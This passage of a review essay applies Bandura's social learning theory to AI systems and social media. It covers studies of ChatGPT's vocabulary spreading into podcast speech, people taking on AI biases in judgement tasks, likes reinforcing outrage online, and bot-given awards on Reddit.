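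In Bandura's scheme, those first seconds involve attention, the earliest of the four processes. A viewer who scrolls past will learn nothing from the video. The AI label therefore looks more effective than the advertising disclosure in the snack experiment, which did not reduce how much children ate, but the two studies measured different outcomes. The field experiment measured whether people kept watching, and nobody knows whether those who did were any less likely to copy what they saw.

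The two labels also give viewers different information. "Advertisement" means that someone paid for the praise, while "AI-generated" means that the person shown does not exist and has never used the product. A viewer might care about only one of these facts. The "AI-generated" label does not show which company controls the character, although this may be more useful to know when the character recommends a loan or a diet.

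A label also doesn't remove the features that make a character seem social. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* points out that a face, a voice and a sympathetic manner remain after disclosure, though people may interpret them differently. Nass and Reeves's participants also always knew they were dealing with computers.

### AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. A virtual influencer shows everyone the same video, but a companion answers each user individually and may do so every day. This makes the relationship less one-sided than the parasocial relationships viewers form with performers, although the companion is not a person.

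The number of people who use companions shows how many have had the chance to learn from one, not how many have imitated it. Repeated use could make a companion less influential. Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and repeatedly rated the relationship. They were enthusiastic at first, but their ratings of intimacy and likability fell with each conversation. That chatbot was much less capable than today's companions, which may hold people's interest for longer. Nearly all the experiments on robots and virtual influencers involve a single short encounter, so they cannot show whether people imitate a machine more as they get to know it or less as they get bored.

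A companion also has few actions to copy, because it has no body or daily routine. Users mostly encounter its language, including its turns of phrase, opinions and way of handling an argument. To test whether users imitate these, researchers could randomly assign people to companions that differ in one habit, such as apologising first after a quarrel, and later observe how the users behave with their friends.

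## How an AI system's words and judgements pass to its users

A chatbot's vocabulary is easier to trace than anything else a person could pick up from it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used words such as "delve" far more often than people did, so researchers could look for these words in human speech. Someone who says such a word with no chatbot present must have remembered it and produced it, processes Bandura called retention and production.

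### Which words ChatGPT overuses

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, greatly expanded in 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues first measured which words ChatGPT favours, then looked for them in people's speech. They had several versions of OpenAI's language model polish, improve or clarify research abstracts that people had written without ChatGPT. For each word, they divided the odds that an edited abstract contained it by the odds that an original did. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the word's GPT score, so a word that editing makes neither more nor less common scores 0. "Delve" scored above 4, which means the odds of finding it were more than 50 times as high in the edited abstracts. "Underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" also scored high.

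"Delve" soon became more common in scientific writing, but this is weak evidence that anyone had learned the word, because an author can paste in an AI-written paragraph containing words she wouldn't have used herself. Yakura and colleagues therefore studied speech and found a similar rise in the word's use across 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but some lecturers may have been reading from notes that ChatGPT helped to write.

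Conversation on podcasts was more spontaneous. The researchers kept episodes in which at least two speakers took turns, then removed those that sounded scripted. To identify these, they used a program trained on human ratings of hesitations, repetitions and self-corrections, which was right about 90 per cent of the time. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk. Some scripted speech probably remains, such as advertisements and the host's prepared questions.

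### Building a comparison from other words

"Delve" might have become more popular after 2022 even without ChatGPT. To estimate how often podcasters would have said it in that case, Yakura and colleagues used the synthetic control method, comparing "delve" with a weighted mix of other words. Alberto Abadie and colleagues had used the same method to study California's tobacco control programme, comparing California with a weighted mix of other states because no single state was a good match.

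The researchers measured the share of episodes each month that contained a given word. They compared "delve" only with words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. They also excluded the 20 words closest to it in meaning, because people who start saying "delve" may say "explore" less. From the rest, they chose the 100 whose popularity had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release. A program then gave these words non-negative weights adding up to one, so that their weighted average followed "delve" as closely as possible up to the release. The researchers used the same average after the release to estimate how popular "delve" would have been without ChatGPT.

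An invented example with two comparison words, each with a weight of one half, shows the arithmetic.

| Share of episodes containing the word | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison word A | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Comparison word B | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Average of A and B (synthetic control) | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Word that ChatGPT overuses | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 3.9% |

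The overused word rose from 2.4 to 3.9 per cent. The existing trend would have taken it to only 2.6 per cent, so the effect was to make the word 50 per cent more common than expected.

To test whether such a gap could have arisen by chance, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had promoted that word instead. None of them diverged from its control after the release as much as "delve" did, relative to how closely each word and its control had matched before. That gives a p-value of 1 in 101, the lowest this test can produce.

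The method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect how often people use the comparison words. Yakura and colleagues cannot guarantee this, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might affect the whole language a little. If it did, their estimate would still measure how much more ChatGPT affected the words it overuses than the comparison words.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44 per cent above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95 per cent interval of 22 to 63 per cent. It was 32 per cent above in education podcasts and 31 per cent above in business podcasts, although the evidence for education was slightly weaker. In sports podcasts it was 7 per cent below. This order makes sense if people who discuss technology see more AI-written text than people who discuss sports, but nobody measured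 how much the speakers had seen.

The result does not depend on one word. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly, and only two became clearly less common. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, these words showed no acceleration on average. Words that ChatGPT underuses did not decline. This is consistent with learning by exposure, because a reader can pick up a word from a chatbot's answer but is unlikely to notice one that is missing.

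"Delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the data, ending in April 2026, it was 15 per cent below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below in a sample covering all subjects. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high.

At about the time use of "delve" began to fall, OpenAI gave free users a newer language model that used the word less, and the public began to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI-written text. Seeing the word less often could explain why its use returned to normal, but doesn't explain well why it fell below normal, especially as other words that ChatGPT underuses had not declined. Some speakers were probably avoiding "delve" so as not to sound like a chatbot. This looks like Bandura's distinction between acquisition and performance, in that people can learn a word from an AI system without noticing, then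 stop saying it out of embarrassment even though they still know it.

### An experiment with mugs and cups

The podcasts cannot show where a speaker picked up a word. He may have read it in a chatbot's answer or in an article someone else wrote with ChatGPT, or heard it from another podcaster. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 adults played a picture game with a chatbot.

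In each of 12 rounds, the chatbot described one of six pictures and the participant guessed which one it meant. The researchers had told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" or "cup", "fix" or "repair", and "glossy" or "shiny". They chose the word at random for each participant. After learning whether the guess was right, the participant described the correct picture aloud. Participants then did unrelated puzzles for three minutes. Finally, without the chatbot, they described new pictures as if for a future human player.

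During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the other word 17 per cent of the time. After the puzzles, the figures were 58 and 23 per cent. When the researchers asked which of the two words they preferred, participants chose the chatbot's 63 per cent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

The researchers assigned the words at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. People also used its words for new pictures, so they were not just repeating a description they had just read. This is good evidence that they retained the words for a few minutes. Yakura and colleagues call the effect entrenchment, meaning that repetition has strengthened the word in long-term memory, but they did not test anyone the next day.

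Saying the words aloud may also have contributed to the effect. Each of the chatbot's words came up four times and participants described every picture themselves, so many had said "mug" several times by the end. They may also have thought "mug" was the sensible word to use with another player of the same game. A stricter test would be to telephone them a week later on another pretext and get them to talk about their kitchens.

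The chatbot in the experiment changed which familiar word came to mind. The experiment did not test whether people learn new words from a chatbot, since every adult already knows both "mug" and "cup". Most podcasters presumably knew "delve" before 2022 as well, so the two results are consistent. Both differ from the Bobo doll experiments, in which children learned acts they would have been unlikely to invent.

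### Whether AI started the change or sped it up

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, searched a much smaller collection of unscripted speech, 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, for 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI. Half the episodes were from before 2022 and half were from 2023 to 2025. Twenty of the 34 words appeared in the podcasts. As a group, these 20 became about 23 per cent more common, while 87 of their synonyms hardly changed in frequency.

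The individual words were less consistent. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, but "realm", which many people consider typical of chatbots, became significantly rarer. "Align" also became more common, perhaps only because podcasters were talking more about aligning AI with human values. The increase in "delve" was not statistically significant.

That last result is no reason to doubt Yakura and colleagues' finding. The increase was 47 per cent, almost the same as their 44, though the match is partly luck because the two studies measure frequency differently. Anderson and colleagues had a smaller sample. Their figures imply that "delve" occurred roughly 30 times in the earlier episodes and 50 times in the later ones, which is too few to rule out chance. Their later period also runs into 2025, when use of the word was already declining.

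Anderson and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about the cause. Many of the words AI uses unusually often were already becoming more common in writing before ChatGPT existed. Language models may have picked up these trends and spread them faster, as television might spread slang that teenagers had already started using. If so, a simple comparison of writing before and after ChatGPT would overstate AI's effect.

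The synthetic control deals with much of this problem, because the comparison words had been following the same trend as "delve". It cannot rule out that the words ChatGPT overuses were about to become fashionable in 2023 anyway, though it would be a strange coincidence for so many unrelated words to take off just after the chatbot became popular. Anderson and colleagues think that only a study that follows individual speakers for years and records how much AI-written text each one reads could settle the matter. Until then, the best reading is that ChatGPT made some of these words noticeably more common in speech for a while. They are still rare, and even after its rise, "delve" occurred only about once in every 230,000 words in the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied.

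### Learning a biased judgement

People can also take on an AI system's judgements, including wrong ones. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, began with a small human error. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time.

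Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time. It exaggerated the error because the human answers were so inconsistent. When faces poorly predict people's answers, a network can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. The network was only three points off when trained on accurate answers with the same three-point bias, but it classified every set as sad when trained on random answers with that bias.

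A new group of participants then judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answers matter most because participants could not have copied them from the network. These answers were "sad" 51 per cent of the time in the first of six blocks and 61 per cent in the last.

Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, and in two groups the researchers lied about the source.

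| Whose answers participants saw | Whose they believed they saw | How often they gave way when the other answer differed | Own first answers of "sad", first block to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's | AI's | 33% | 51% to 61% |
| AI's | A person's | 17% | 51% to 55% |
| People's | AI's | 32% | 49% to 55% |
| People's | A person's | 11% | No detectable change |

Changing an answer to match a source's is advice-taking, and it depended mostly on whether the source was labelled as an AI. People changed their minds about a third of the time when they thought the answer came from an AI, whether or not it did. The drift in their own first answers is better evidence of learning, and it depended on both the label and how biased the source's answers were. People can therefore often take a source's advice but learn less from it.

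In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. After each estimate, they decided how much weight to give an algorithm's answer before seeing it. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. While working with it, people overestimated by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 beforehand. In a follow-up with more practice and only this algorithm, the shift reached about 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's own error. Working with an accurate algorithm cut people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

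Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people, differing in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. In a group that saw abstract patterns instead of the pictures, the figure went from 28 to 27 per cent.

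None of these experiments tested whether the bias lasted. In the tasks with faces and dots, the AI was still giving answers when the researchers measured its effect. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem to a greater degree. In its four experiments with 782 people, AI suggestions could strengthen or reverse gender stereotypes in first impressions of strangers' faces. But the suggestions were on the screen while participants chose, so participants may have been taking advice that they would ignore a minute later.

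### Repeating an AI's errors after it has gone

To find out what people retain from using an AI system, researchers have to test them afterwards without it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, did this with a simulated medical test. Participants looked at squares of dark and light cells, which they took to be tissue samples, and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for the other half, a majority of light cells did.

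In one experiment, a supposed AI labelled each sample of cells "positive" or "negative", using answers the researchers had written. Most of its labels were right, but it always mislabelled samples with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones. People working alone rarely made this mistake. People working with the AI often did, and many kept making it after the researchers told them the AI was switched off.

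In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the procedure with an AI that failed on the opposite samples, those with 60 per cent dark cells. The table shows errors on whichever samples the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment (199 people) | AI in first phase | 35% | 18% |
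| | Never had AI | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment (197 people) | AI in first phase | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, third experiment (243 people) | AI in first phase, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| | AI in first phase, warned it might err | 32% | 15% |
| | Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Practising alone first did not protect people, although the 2023 researchers had hoped it would. Participants who started without the AI made errors on 7 per cent of these samples, then on 37 per cent once it began advising them. Complete trust in the AI does not explain this, since 81 per cent of participants in that experiment said they had noticed it making mistakes.

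Vicente and Matute offered two explanations for the errors that remained. People who have relied on an AI may need time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from its answers. The results fit the second explanation better. If participants had just been careless, they should also have made mistakes on the samples with 60 per cent dark cells, which are just as far from an even split in the other direction, but they got only 1 or 2 per cent of those wrong.

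Further evidence comes from samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which neither answer was correct. Participants saw these only while the AI was off, so it never labelled them. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 2.9 out of five in line with its bias, on average, compared with 2.2 among those who never had it. In the third, the averages were 3.7 for people who had already used the AI and 2.7 for those who had not yet used it.

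All of this would follow if some participants had moved the boundary, for example by diagnosing the disease once 40 per cent of cells were dark instead of 50. They would then have worked out a rule from examples and applied it to new cases, as in Bandura's abstract modelling. But participants differed widely, and many resisted the AI's errors entirely, so the averages don't show that everyone's boundary shifted a little.

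The 2026 experiments are a useful replication because when the AI erred on a different kind of sample, participants did too. But the same researchers ran them with much the same task, so they are not an independent check. The participants were also students and online volunteers with no medical knowledge against which to check the AI's advice, and they worked alone only minutes after using it. Vicente and Matute cite evidence from real clinics in a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believed that the clinicians had guessed the AI's criteria and unintentionally adopted them.

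The evidence that warnings help is mixed. In the second 2026 experiment, people who had read that AI can be biased and make mistakes later repeated about 14 per cent of its errors, compared with 28 per cent for those who had read no warning. In the third, the warning made almost no difference while people were using the AI. Afterwards, the warned group repeated 15 per cent of the errors and the unwarned group 24 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute stress that the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI. This doesn't prove that the warning worked, because the warned group's result fell between those of the other two groups and may have been too close to both for the experiment to detect a difference.

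### Whether errors grow as they go round

If people learn from AI systems and companies train new systems on what people write and decide, small errors might grow with each round. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a loop in which biased AI output affects human decisions, which end up in the next system's training data. It cites hiring experiments in which participants almost exactly mirrored the racial preferences of a moderately biased AI. Yakura and colleagues have a related worry about language. People who have picked up ChatGPT's habits are no longer an independent source of the fresh speech and writing that researchers had hoped would keep future language models from drifting.

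No experiment described here has followed an error from people to an AI system, on to other people, and then into a new system. Glickman and Sharot passed an error from people to a network and on to other people, but they didn't train a second network on the second group's answers to see whether it was worse than the first. People differ from one another and have other sources of information, which could slow or stop the error's growth. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) mentions an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues on networks that revised stories. Networks made up only of AI systems lost variety, while mixed networks of people and AI systems balanced creativity and variety better. The history of "delve" is also mildly encouraging, since people noticed the word and came to dislike it, and OpenAI's newer systems stopped overusing it. But a bias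 in medical diagnosis or hiring would be much harder for the people involved to notice than an odd word.

### Observation, alignment or feedback

People in conversation often start using the same words without deciding to. A guest who usually says "sofa" may soon switch to "couch" if the host keeps saying it. Psychologists call this alignment, and part of it seems to be automatic, because a recently heard word comes to mind more easily. Yakura and colleagues favour this explanation for the results of their picture game, since hardly anyone noticed the chatbot's vocabulary and nobody gained anything by adopting it.

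Bandura's observational learning is more selective, because it depends on whom people attend to and what they expect to gain. Yakura and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that people took up "delve" because it sounded articulate. That may be right for podcasters, but "mug" sounds no more articulate than "cup", so people in the experiment may have adopted words through a different process.

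A variation on the picture game could distinguish automatic alignment from Bandura's theory. Participants would watch the chatbot describe pictures to another player. In one group, the player would understand "mug" and choose correctly, while in the other, the player would misunderstand it and choose wrongly. Automatic alignment predicts that both groups will pick up the word equally, because they have met it equally often. Bandura's theory predicts that people who saw the word fail will use it less, but will remember it just as well if the researcher then pays them to recall the chatbot's words. The 1965 Bobo doll experiment also measured imitation first and then rewarded recall.

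The main rival explanation for the judgements is ordinary learning from feedback. In the task with faces, participants answered and then saw the AI's answer, 300 times. They could have learned from its answers as a pupil learns from marks, without ever seeing the teacher do the work. To test this, one group could judge faces and then see the AI's answers, while another only watched the AI answer. Both groups would then judge new faces alone. If the watchers became equally biased, feedback on their own answers would not be necessary for the bias.

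Glickman and Sharot came close to running this test. At one stage, participants watched 100 answers from earlier participants, then judged ten sets of faces alone and answered "sad" 55 per cent of the time. But the people they watched were only slightly biased, in a direction the watchers probably leaned already, so there was almost nothing to learn. Repeating the procedure with the network's more biased answers would be much more informative. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, participants only watched, so feedback cannot explain the result. However, the pictures showed what financial managers supposedly look like, not how to judge anything, so they belong with the television stereotypes that Bandura thought could distort people's view of the world.

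In the tissue experiments, nobody told participants whether they were right, which makes feedback a weaker explanation. But participants classified every sample themselves, so those who followed the AI had practised its mistakes, and practice alone can form a habit. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes a study in which people played a bargaining game and could reject unfair offers at a cost to themselves. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more of these offers and continued to do so later when no AI was involved, although they had not been copying anyone. To test whether habit also explains the tissue results, researchers could show some participants the samples with the AI's labels and not ask them to classify any until the AI is off.

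## How rewards and self-confidence decide what people act on

Bandura thought people act on what they have learned when they expect to gain from it and believe they can do it. So podcasters who had picked up "delve" could still stop saying it once it made them sound like a chatbot.

### Direct, vicarious and self-produced incentives

Direct incentives, vicarious ones (what the act brought someone else) and self-produced ones (pride or shame) can support or oppose one another. Bandura thought behaviour is most secure when a person's conscience and other people both approve of it. When these incentives conflict, people usually follow the stronger one. Someone with unpopular convictions may voice them only among friends, but a few people will endure long mistreatment rather than keep quiet. People with few firm standards of their own tend to do whatever brings rewards.

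Seeing a model succeed motivates observers only if they believe that the act caused the success, that it would work for them too, and that they can do it. A 50-year-old man may believe that singing videos made a teenager famous but expect people to laugh at his own.

How much people value a reward also depends on what others receive. In Bandura's example, a pay rise pleases someone whose colleagues got less for similar work and annoys someone whose colleagues got more. Imitation can also remove a reward. People adopt a new style of clothing to stand out, but the style stops bringing status once everyone has copied it.

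### Self-efficacy and its four sources

Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, distinguished outcome expectations from self-efficacy. An outcome expectation is a person's estimate that an act will lead to a certain result, while self-efficacy is the person's belief that they can carry out the act. Someone may be sure that daily running improves health but also sure that they could never keep it up.

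Self-efficacy is also more specific than general self-confidence. A nervous speaker may feel able to address five colleagues but not fifty, and her confidence may or may not extend to job interviews. That confidence may be destroyed by one bad talk or survive several.

Bandura thought people judge what they can do from four sources of information. Their own past results count most, although people discount successes they put down to luck or someone's help. Watching others is less reliable because its effect depends on how similar the observer and the model are. People with phobias gained more from watching someone who struggled and persisted than from watching someone who found the task easy. Encouragement is easy to give but has a weak effect, and people who then fail may stop believing whoever encouraged them. People also judge by their bodily state, for example by taking a racing heart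 as a sign that they cannot cope.

These sources can lead two people to react differently to the same model. Suppose Maya and Tom watch a video in which a graphic designer lists her achievements that year, asks her manager for a pay rise and gets it. Both remember what she did, both want more money, and both think a well-made request has a 60 per cent chance of success.

| Source of self-efficacy | Maya | Tom |
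|---|---|---|
| Past results | Once persuaded her landlord to lower the rent | Once asked for a rise, lost his thread and apologised |
| Watching others | Notices that the designer is nervous but keeps going | Sees a polished speaker who is nothing like him |
| Encouragement | A colleague who knows her work says she can do it | The caption says "Anyone can do this!" |
| Bodily state | Takes her racing heart for ordinary nerves | Takes his racing heart as a sign that he will fail |

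Maya is 90 per cent sure that she could ask for a pay rise well, and Tom is 20 per cent sure that he could. If a well-made request has a 60 per cent chance of working and a badly made one never works, Maya sees a 54 per cent chance of a rise (0.9 × 0.6) and Tom sees a 12 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.6). They may dread an awkward meeting equally, but only Maya thinks the rise is worth the risk, so only she asks.

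Bandura did not propose this formula, but it shows what would help Tom. Convincing him that good requests always succeed would raise his chance only to 20 per cent, while rehearsing with a friend until he was 80 per cent sure of himself would raise it to 48 per cent. An influencer would therefore do more to motivate people like Tom by building their confidence than by showing them bigger rewards.

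Research on education and careers supports Bandura's ranking of the sources of self-efficacy. *Unique effects and moderators of effects of sources on self-efficacy*, a meta-analysis, reports that people's own accomplishments were the dominant influence in every group studied. The other three sources predicted self-efficacy only weakly once the analysis controlled for these accomplishments. Influencers can provide two of the weaker sources, example and encouragement, but they cannot give viewers accomplishments of their own.

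Examples and encouragement may be enough to get people to act when the act is easy to try. Bandura cited a 1987 study by Meyerowitz and Chaiken that compared four ways health messages might work: by giving facts, causing fear, changing people's view of the risk, or raising self-efficacy. The messages led people to adopt preventive habits mainly by raising self-efficacy.

It is hard to show that confidence itself makes people act, because confident people are often more skilled and have succeeded before. Researchers came close to testing this by giving people with phobias false readings suggesting that the feared object no longer upset them. In the better-designed studies, this hardly reduced avoidance. Bandura thought that false reassurance was a poor way to create lasting confidence. If he was right, it is difficult to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the experience that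 produced it.

### Likes and the learning of rewards

A like is a direct reward for the person who posts and a vicarious one for everyone who sees it. A teenager who gets 200 likes for a dance video learns that dance videos win approval, and a classmate who sees the number can learn this without posting anything. Before she posts her own, the classmate still has to believe that she can dance and that people would like her video too. People compare likes as they compare pay, so 50 likes may please someone whose friends get 20 but disappoint someone whose friends get 500.

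Theories of reward learning describe how direct rewards change what a person expects. Their simplest equation is:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward − old expectation)

The difference in brackets is called the prediction error, and the learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one result changes the expectation. Suppose someone expects 10 likes, gets 30 and has a learning rate of 0.2. Her expectation rises to 14. If the next post also gets 30, it rises to 17.2. The steps become smaller as her expectation approaches 30, so if every post gets 30 likes, her expectation eventually almost stops changing.

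*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström and colleagues, 2021) applied reward learning to how soon people post again. When each post earns many likes, people miss more likes by waiting, so they should post sooner. In an online experiment, 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes, and received likes that seemed to come from other participants. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. The researchers varied the order.

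In an experiment, people waited longer between posts when likes were scarce (p = 0.013). Because the researchers controlled the likes, this is good evidence that likes affect how often people post, at least over a few minutes. It does not show that likes change what people post. It is also not evidence of imitation, because participants could learn from their own likes.

### How feedback teaches people to express outrage

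Likes may also influence what people say. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied outrage on Twitter. They counted a tweet as outrage if it expressed feelings such as anger or disgust at a moral violation, along with blame or a wish to punish someone. They trained a program to recognise outrage from 26,000 labelled tweets, then used it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users.

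About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018. The others, who were less political, had tweeted about a passenger being dragged off an overbooked United Airlines plane. In both groups, users who got twice as many likes and shares for outrage expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on their next day of tweeting. At that rate, someone who writes one outraged tweet a day would write one extra outraged tweet every 33 to 50 days.

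Brady and colleagues pointed out that such a small effect could matter across a whole network, or for politicians, whose feedback can grow to much more than double. But they found that people who had been tweeting for longer responded less to recent feedback. This fits the equation, because experienced users should already know roughly what to expect. It also means the effect on one person probably does not keep growing.

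The researchers tested prediction errors more directly by treating a person's average feedback over the previous week as the feedback they expected. In both groups, people expressed more outrage after getting more feedback than expected. Getting less feedback than expected reduced outrage only in the Kavanaugh group. One reason may be that platforms show the likes a post receives but not the ones it fails to get.

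People also expressed more outrage if they belonged to politically extreme networks, whatever their own politics. They may have learned this from the people around them, or people who enjoy outrage may have chosen to join extreme networks. The researchers could not tell which from the Twitter data, so they ran two experiments with 120 people each.

Participants in the first experiment scrolled through 12 tweets from what they believed was their new network. One group saw nine outraged tweets, which had more likes than the other three. The other group saw only neutral tweets. Everyone then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. Posting an outraged tweet earned more likes on average in both groups.

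The first choice best shows the effect of observation, because participants had not yet received any likes of their own. People who had seen the outraged feed chose outrage by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen the neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. Both groups then chose outrage more often as the likes came in, but the neutral-feed group changed more. It had more to learn, since nothing in its feed had suggested that outrage would be rewarded.

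Outrage was both more common and better rewarded in the outraged feed, so participants may have been following the majority or responding to a vicarious reward. The researchers had also asked them to work out what the network liked, so their first choice may have been a guess about how to do well at the task. Since participants picked from tweets that other people had written, the experiment does not show that anyone felt outraged.

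The second experiment rewarded each group for posting the kind of tweet its own feed had shown. People with the neutral feed now learned to choose neutral tweets. People can therefore learn from likes to be calm as well as outraged, depending on what the audience rewards.

People may also misjudge what their audience feels. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a post, then asked other people to judge this from the post. Readers thought the writers were more outraged than the writers reported. Someone who tries to match the mood of such a network could sound angrier than most of its members feel.

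The design of the feedback also affects what people act on. Most platforms count likes but show no similar count of negative reactions. Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023) examined this design in *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*. Suppose a moderate post pleases 30 readers and annoys 10, while an extreme one pleases 40 and annoys 60. A writer who sees only likes will think the extreme post did better, without seeing that it annoyed more people than it pleased.

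In simulations of people learning from feedback, the simulated people generally expressed more extreme opinions when they could not see negative reactions. Twitter data and online experiments supported the researchers' main assumptions. The researchers concluded that showing negative reactions could reduce extreme posts under certain conditions. Showing them would presumably also make platforms less pleasant for people whose posts are unpopular but not extreme.

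### Awards from people and bots on Reddit

An experiment on a real platform found that rewards had much less effect. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to users of Reddit, a discussion site where bots are common, in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. The experiment ran from April 2025 to January 2026 and covered 2,442 posts and comments in 12 popular forums for advice and general knowledge. The researchers chose recent, uncontroversial contributions by fairly inexperienced users.

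The researchers randomly assigned each contribution to one of nine conditions, with 263 to 275 contributions in each. In one condition, they did nothing. In the other eight, they used an account to give the user an award, which cost a dollar to send and appeared as a badge under the contribution. The account looked like either an ordinary person's or an obvious bot's, and the bot's message began "I'm a bot, beep boop". They also gave one of four reasons for the award, either praising the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity or saying that the post had won a lottery.

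Oda and colleagues expected people to take a lottery result or praise for logic more seriously from a bot, and praise for empathy or morality more seriously from a human. They compared what users did in the 12 hours after the award with what they did in the week before it.

None of the eight awards made users post significantly more than users who got no award. Those who won the bot's lottery made fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (p = 0.009). Their posts also became less positive in tone (p = 0.037), although the researchers could measure tone only for the 545 users who had written enough. The lottery seemed to discourage people, although the researchers had predicted that it would be more convincing coming from a bot.

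Users did notice who had sent the award, since they were more likely to reply privately to a human account than to a bot. Fewer replied to the human account when it mentioned a lottery than when it praised their logic or morals. When a human account praised someone's morals, that person's later posts got more votes than those of users without an award (p = 0.048). Among users who replied to a human account, moral praise was also associated with more posting (p = 0.042). But people who answer a message from a stranger may be more active anyway, so this is weak evidence that the praise made them post more.

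The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large if the award had no effect, are a serious problem because they were not corrected for the number of tests. The researchers had planned to correct them, but reported them uncorrected after finding so little. They compared eight awards with no award on nine measures of activity, content and response, which makes 72 comparisons. Chance alone would make three or four of these significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and they found four. They acknowledged that the result for moral praise is no longer significant under a stricter test, and the fall after the bot's lottery needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

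The lack of a rise is more believable, but it does not show that online rewards never work. An earlier Reddit experiment with about three times as many people found that anonymous awards made people contribute more, though it compared only one kind of award with none. Reddit has since replaced its award system, and a signed message from a stranger may look more like an invitation to chat than recognition. Some users may also not have noticed the award.

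The result is also compatible with the Twitter study. Groups of about 270 people, whose activity varies enormously from day to day, are far too small to show a change of 2 or 3 per cent. People also learn much less from a single award than from a stream of likes. Bandura noted in 1977 that the effect of a reward depends on what people think it means, and that a reward they see as unrelated to their behaviour may have no effect on it. A lottery prize is clearly such a reward, which would explain why the lottery did not encourage people, but not why praise also failed to.

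The Reddit experiment tested direct rewards, not imitation, because the accounts demonstrated nothing for users to copy. Other readers could see the badge, which might have worked as a vicarious reward. But the researchers measured how readers responded to the winner's later posts, not whether they began to write like the winner.

### Exercising with a virtual double

If similarity makes a model more persuasive, people might be persuaded most by watching themselves. In *Virtual Self-Modeling*, Fox and Bailenson (2009) tested this by using photographs to put each participant's face on a computer-generated body. Participants watched this double through a virtual reality headset, as they would watch another person.

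In the first of three studies, 63 students did 36 repetitions of an arm exercise with light weights, then stood still for two minutes. For one group, the double became 1 per cent narrower with each repetition and 1 per cent wider for every three seconds they stood still. A second group saw a double that did not change, and a third saw an empty room. The researchers then told everyone they could leave or keep exercising.

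The second study, in which 53 people marched on the spot, compared each participant's double with a stranger of the same sex and similar age. Some figures got thinner when the participant exercised, and others got fatter when the participant stopped. In the third study, 73 students watched a figure for about five minutes while memorising numbers that flashed on its chest. The next day they reported how much they had exercised since.

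| Study | What participants saw | Average exercise |
|---|---|---|
| First | Own double getting thinner and fatter | 16.0 repetitions |
| | Own double, not changing | 1.7 repetitions |
| | Empty room | 0.6 repetitions |
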